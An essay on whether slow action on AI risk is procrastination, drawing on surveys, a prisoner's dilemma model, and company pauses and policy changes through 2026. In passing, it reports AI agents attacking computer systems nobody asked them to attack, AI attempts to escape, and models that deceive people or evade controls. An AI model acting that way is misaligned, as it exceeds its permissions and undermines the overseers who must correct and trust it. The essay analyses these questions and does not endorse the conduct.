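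This may be an accurate judgment rather than optimism bias. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would be right to expect to keep theirs, just as the householders on the hill were right to think they were safer than average.

Broader questions about harm have a similar problem. In Anthis's surveys, the share of Americans who agreed that AI may harm each group was as follows.

| Who AI may harm | 2021 | 2023 |
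|---|---|---|
| Future generations | 69% | 75% |
| People in the USA | 65% | 70% |
| Me personally | 51% | 59% |

Sensible answers should show some gap, because AI that harms an American respondent also harms someone in the USA, but it can harm other Americans without harming the respondent. Future generations will also live with AI for longer. The more telling result is that most people thought AI might harm them personally, and this share rose by about eight points in two years, slightly more than the other two shares.

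People can also be concerned about AI's effect on both society and themselves. In February 2026, Americans expected AI to affect both more negatively than positively over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026).

### Places, officials and actions

Almost all of this research concerns time or personal risk. Researchers have hardly tested whether AI seems less dangerous when the harm happens somewhere else. They could tell some people that AI had replaced the staff of a company in their own town, tell others that the company was abroad, and compare the policies the two groups want.

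There is also very little evidence about what people do. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast may never write to a politician or change how she votes. Menon and Zhang questioned people only once, so they couldn't see whether anyone later changed their views or retrained.

Officials and AI developers have much more influence over AI than the average survey respondent, but researchers know less about how distance affects their decisions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023 about AI's future impact and regulation. However, local officials don't set national policy, and the surveys predate the events of 2026. AI researchers have given many forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but these don't show whether those who expect it in five years take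 more precautions than those who expect it in thirty. An experiment like Menon and Zhang's with officials or developers as participants would be a first step toward learning how distance affects their decisions.

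## Is slow action on AI risk procrastination?

Critics often accuse AI executives and government officials of knowing about the danger and putting off action. The delay counts as procrastination only if it meets three conditions.

- The people who could act accept that the risk is real.
- A worthwhile step is available to them now.
- They are postponing it for no reason they would endorse.

A delay that doesn't meet all three conditions isn't procrastination, though it may still be a bad mistake. The conditions may hold for an AI company but not for a government, or for only some members of a parliament.

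### From overpopulation on Mars to the missing fire alarm

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who then led research at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the problem is far away and that there will be time to deal with it once it gets closer.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that when to start depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long a solution will take. An asteroid due in 50 years could require work today. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without working out what people would breathe there. If dangerous AI were 30 years off and making it safe took 10 years, work could wait 20 years, but if making it safe took 40, work would already be late. Nobody yet knows how long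 it will take.

Early work can also be wasted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, says that calls in 2023 to pause AI made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that spending an extra year or two on making AI systems do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk.

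Among people who study the danger, few still say it is too far off to work on. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years. They would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI takes over more of AI research. He sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, but was speaking only for himself.

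A different form of the argument is still defensible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They think that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them each has its own speed limit. Rapid laboratory progress since then doesn't refute this, because businesses and hospitals may still be slow to change. But they also reject the idea of a sudden takeoff, and the progress is more of a problem for that view, since Amodei says that AI's growing ability to build its own successors has driven much faster progress since about the summer of 2026. He runs one of the companies concerned, so his account needs independent checking.

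In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people who plan to act once the danger is obvious will never get a signal they agree on. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room while students filled in questionnaires. The smoke was reported by 75% of students who were alone, but by only 10% of those sitting with two of the researchers' assistants, who ignored it. According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm is useful mainly because people who hear it know they won't look foolish if they leave, and he thought there would be no equivalent for advanced AI.

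*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves. It also predicts that people will get used to such evidence, so the next time an AI tries a little harder to escape, it won't be news.

The summer of 2026 partly tested Yudkowsky's prediction that people wouldn't agree on a signal. AI agents at more than one company attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei cites one of these incidents as a reason he changed his mind about slowing down. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an October 2026 editorial from Bloomberg, attributes the incidents mostly to poor oversight and engineering flaws that ordinary security practices can fix. President Trump called talk of AI risk a hoax.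 The prediction has held up so far. But Amodei, who heads a leading company, treated an incident as more serious than outside commentators did, contrary to what the argument about incentives would suggest.

### Who accepts that the danger is real?

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say they take AI risk seriously. In January 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warned of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He had earlier put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). OpenAI said in November that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

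They may not mean it. A commentator at GZERO Media, which covers world politics, notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and benefit if investors think their models are all-powerful. The commentator adds that slowing down would suit companies that are struggling to finance and build enough data centres. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the industry itself imposed the extinction story.

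Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a regulatory filing, where false statements can have legal consequences. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, because companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Statements by employees may be stronger evidence. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. Many of the signatories probably own shares in their employers, but asking for a way to slow their own industry is unlikely to raise the share price.

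People can accept that a danger is real without accepting that they are neglecting it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the right choices can make the risks "very small". If he believes this, he is like a householder who thinks her flood barrier is nearly finished, and his critics are like neighbours who think it is far too low.

Governments are different. Trump doesn't accept the risk, so he isn't procrastinating, just as the neighbour who thinks the council drew the flood map wrongly isn't. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says people should take the laboratories' warnings seriously. But Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that he is much more concerned about cyberattacks and biochemical weapons, and thinks the argument for a threat to human existence requires some severe leaps of logic. Chinese officials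 worry mainly about espionage and the Communist Party's grip on power, according to GZERO Media.

The commentator at GZERO Media expects AI to cause crises, perhaps deadly ones, but not the end of civilisation. According to the Bloomberg editorial, several major expert reviews show no consensus that extinction is likely. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims certainty, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from the same lack of agreement in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he says he isn't claiming precision.

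Disagreement therefore explains a good deal of governments' inaction on extinction risk, but much less of their inaction on cyberattacks, which nearly everyone mentioned here thinks are a serious danger.

### Is there anything worth doing now?

People who accept the danger still disagree about a pause, and a company that doesn't pause because it thinks doing so would be a mistake isn't procrastinating. Irving wants a pause now, as does Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because people would miss its benefits.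 Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Smaller steps have much broader support. The Korea Times' editorial calls on Congress to make companies disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially, clarify who pays for harm, and fund the testing of high-risk models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test the model. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to build resilience and reduce uncertainty, and compulsory disclosure could help with the latter. The charge of procrastination is most plausible for steps like these, because people can favour them whether they think the chance of extinction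 is 50% or near zero.

Planning an ambitious measure could prevent people from taking a simpler one. In the present-bias model, a householder who intends to buy the best flood barrier may never fit cheap door seals. Legislators debating a worldwide slowdown in AI development could likewise neglect to pass a disclosure law, although nothing prevents them from passing one during the debate.

Some of the necessary tools don't exist yet. In their letter, the employees say that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They don't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Developing these tools, like storing steel near the cracked river bank, costs relatively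 little and would shorten the lead time.

Christiano goes further and thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management that would let them slow down more sharply later. David Dalrymple, who works on AI safety at a British government research agency, is less hopeful. He says in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* that economic pressure leaves too little time to develop the science needed to make AI systems reliable, so the next best thing is to limit the damage they can do.

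### Would anyone slow down alone?

Many people in the AI industry say they would like to slow down if everyone else did too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies would each gain 10 from being ahead, lose 10 from being behind and lose 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if one does and 10% if neither does. Whatever its rival does, a company that slows down reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 5 but gives up 10 in competitive position. So both race, and each expects to lose 20, when it would expect to lose only 10 if both slowed down.

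This isn't procrastination, because a procrastinator could do better by changing only their own behaviour, and neither company could. But the result depends on how bad the companies think a catastrophe would be. If each would lose 300, a company that slowed down alone would gain 15 from the lower risk and lose 10, so slowing down would be worthwhile even if the other company raced. Executives who believe that AI could kill everyone, themselves included, therefore can't justify racing by competition alone. They also have to believe that slowing down alone would barely reduce the risk, perhaps because a rival would soon build the same thing.

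Amodei makes the related argument that a responsible leading company can get its competitors to behave better, because they copy practices that attract good staff. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that leading in this way encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which he thinks are still woefully inadequate.

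AI companies slowed down on their own in 2026, for short periods. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and then withheld its latest model over safety concerns. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help make future models more capable.

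In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei's proposed law would require waits of 60 to 90 days, or about 12 to 18 months over six generations. The actual delay would be shorter if companies wouldn't otherwise have used each model immediately, or if they could make up the lost time elsewhere.

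Outsiders can't easily check such pauses either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself when the security work is good enough. Amodei's first proposal was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, partly so that others could verify companies' promises. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Verification matters in a prisoner's dilemma because a company willing to slow down if its rivals do needs to know whether they have.

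Trump applies the same argument to countries. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and rejects regulation that might cost America its lead. He would readily endorse that reason. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. AP says that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Voluntary audits may reveal that a company has broken a promise, but they don't stop it from gaining an advantage by breaking it.

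### Are they waiting to learn more?

Irving thinks the information that would justify waiting won't arrive in time. He says several of the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved, and people can't expect to settle them before it is too late to change course. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that by the time anyone knows when smarter-than-human AI is coming, it may be too late for countries to respond.

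If Irving is right that the answer to a question will come late, waiting for it amounts to deciding not to act. But he can't know that every important answer will come late. Researchers can already study how today's models deceive people or evade controls, and Amodei changed his position partly because of what models did in 2026. Irving's argument is strongest for questions that researchers could settle only by observing a much more capable AI, such as whether it would stay under control once it was able to escape. Even for those questions, uncertainty alone isn't enough to decide which step to take. A mistaken pause could also do damage that is hard to undo, for instance by giving another country a lasting lead.

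The European Union's delay looks more like ordinary strategic waiting. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, moving one group from August 2026 to December 2027 and the other from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, so the EU had something specific to wait for, and it set new dates. A second postponement would be harder to defend if the standards were finished by then. The duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so postponing them is weak evidence of whether Europe is neglecting the risk of losing control of AI.

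The United States Congress hasn't named anything it is waiting for. In September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By December Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress. AP expected some Republicans to help them, but it also expected that legislation would have trouble keeping up with the technology.

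Slow action on AI risk may partly reflect slow institutions rather than procrastination. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A committee that works on a bill every week for two years isn't putting it off, though the bill may still arrive too late. Congress also has no single intention that it could fail to act on. Disagreement between members who want a law and members who oppose it can cause years of inaction without anyone procrastinating.

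### Can a threshold keep a promise alive?

Some AI companies have set thresholds for action, much as space agencies have for asteroids. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon unless certain protections are in place. This lets the company postpone an expensive measure without abandoning it, and it lets people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous agree on what to do if it does.

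The company has to set the threshold early enough to prepare the protection in time, be able to tell when a model has crossed the threshold, and keep its word when doing so becomes expensive. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

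Anthropic may have made this change because it learned that a lone pause would mostly help less careful rivals, which is a reason it could defend. Or keeping the promise may have seemed a bigger sacrifice as it drew closer, just as a flood barrier seems more expensive on the day the householder has to pay. We can't tell which explanation is right from the revision alone, because someone who is present-biased could sincerely give the first reason. The revision does show that a pledge is a poor commitment device if the company that made it can rewrite it.

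Anthropic's pledge to pause was also an unreliable guide to what the company would do. It dropped the pledge, and later that year it delayed its next training run. A company can act without a threshold, but then outsiders don't know beforehand when it will act or how long the action will last.

In November both companies proposed thresholds that wouldn't depend on one company's word. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants a qualified agency to set them and to block models that exceed them without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't suggest what they should be. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company wants to base thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it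 were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure means better predictions.

An agreed number would be harder to reinterpret than a phrase such as "significant lead". But a model could become more dangerous without getting much better at predicting text, for example if a company gave it better tools. That may be why OpenAI also wants to use other tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, and neither proposal yet specifies what would make a company stop.

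### Which observations would settle it?

Each explanation for the delay predicts something different about what people will do next.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Disagreement about the danger | People act once their own estimate of the risk rises |
| Competition | Companies slow down when they can verify that rivals have, and support rules that bind themselves |
| Waiting to learn | They say in advance what they are waiting for, and act when it arrives |
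| Slow institutions | Work on the measure continues, at about the speed of other laws |
| Procrastination | They call a step overdue, then let their own dates pass although nothing relevant has changed |

So far, the companies' behaviour fits disagreement and competition better than procrastination. Amodei called for slower progress after his view of the danger changed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for standards that would apply to everyone. However, the companies risk little by asking for a law while the president opposes one. If Congress drafted a bill with real penalties, their support for it or lobbying to weaken it would be stronger evidence.

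If China offered a slowdown that America could verify, Trump's response would help show why he has refused one so far. If he accepted, his main reason for refusing until then was probably competition. If he still refused, his belief that the danger is a hoax would be the better explanation.

Procrastination is easiest to identify when a step requires little sacrifice, because the other explanations don't excuse much delay. A company gives up very little advantage over its competitors by reporting safety incidents confidentially, and a legislator can want those reports without believing that AI could cause human extinction. If members of the new Congress who call disclosure urgent have the votes for it but keep moving it to the next session without giving a reason, they will find it hard to deny that they are procrastinating.
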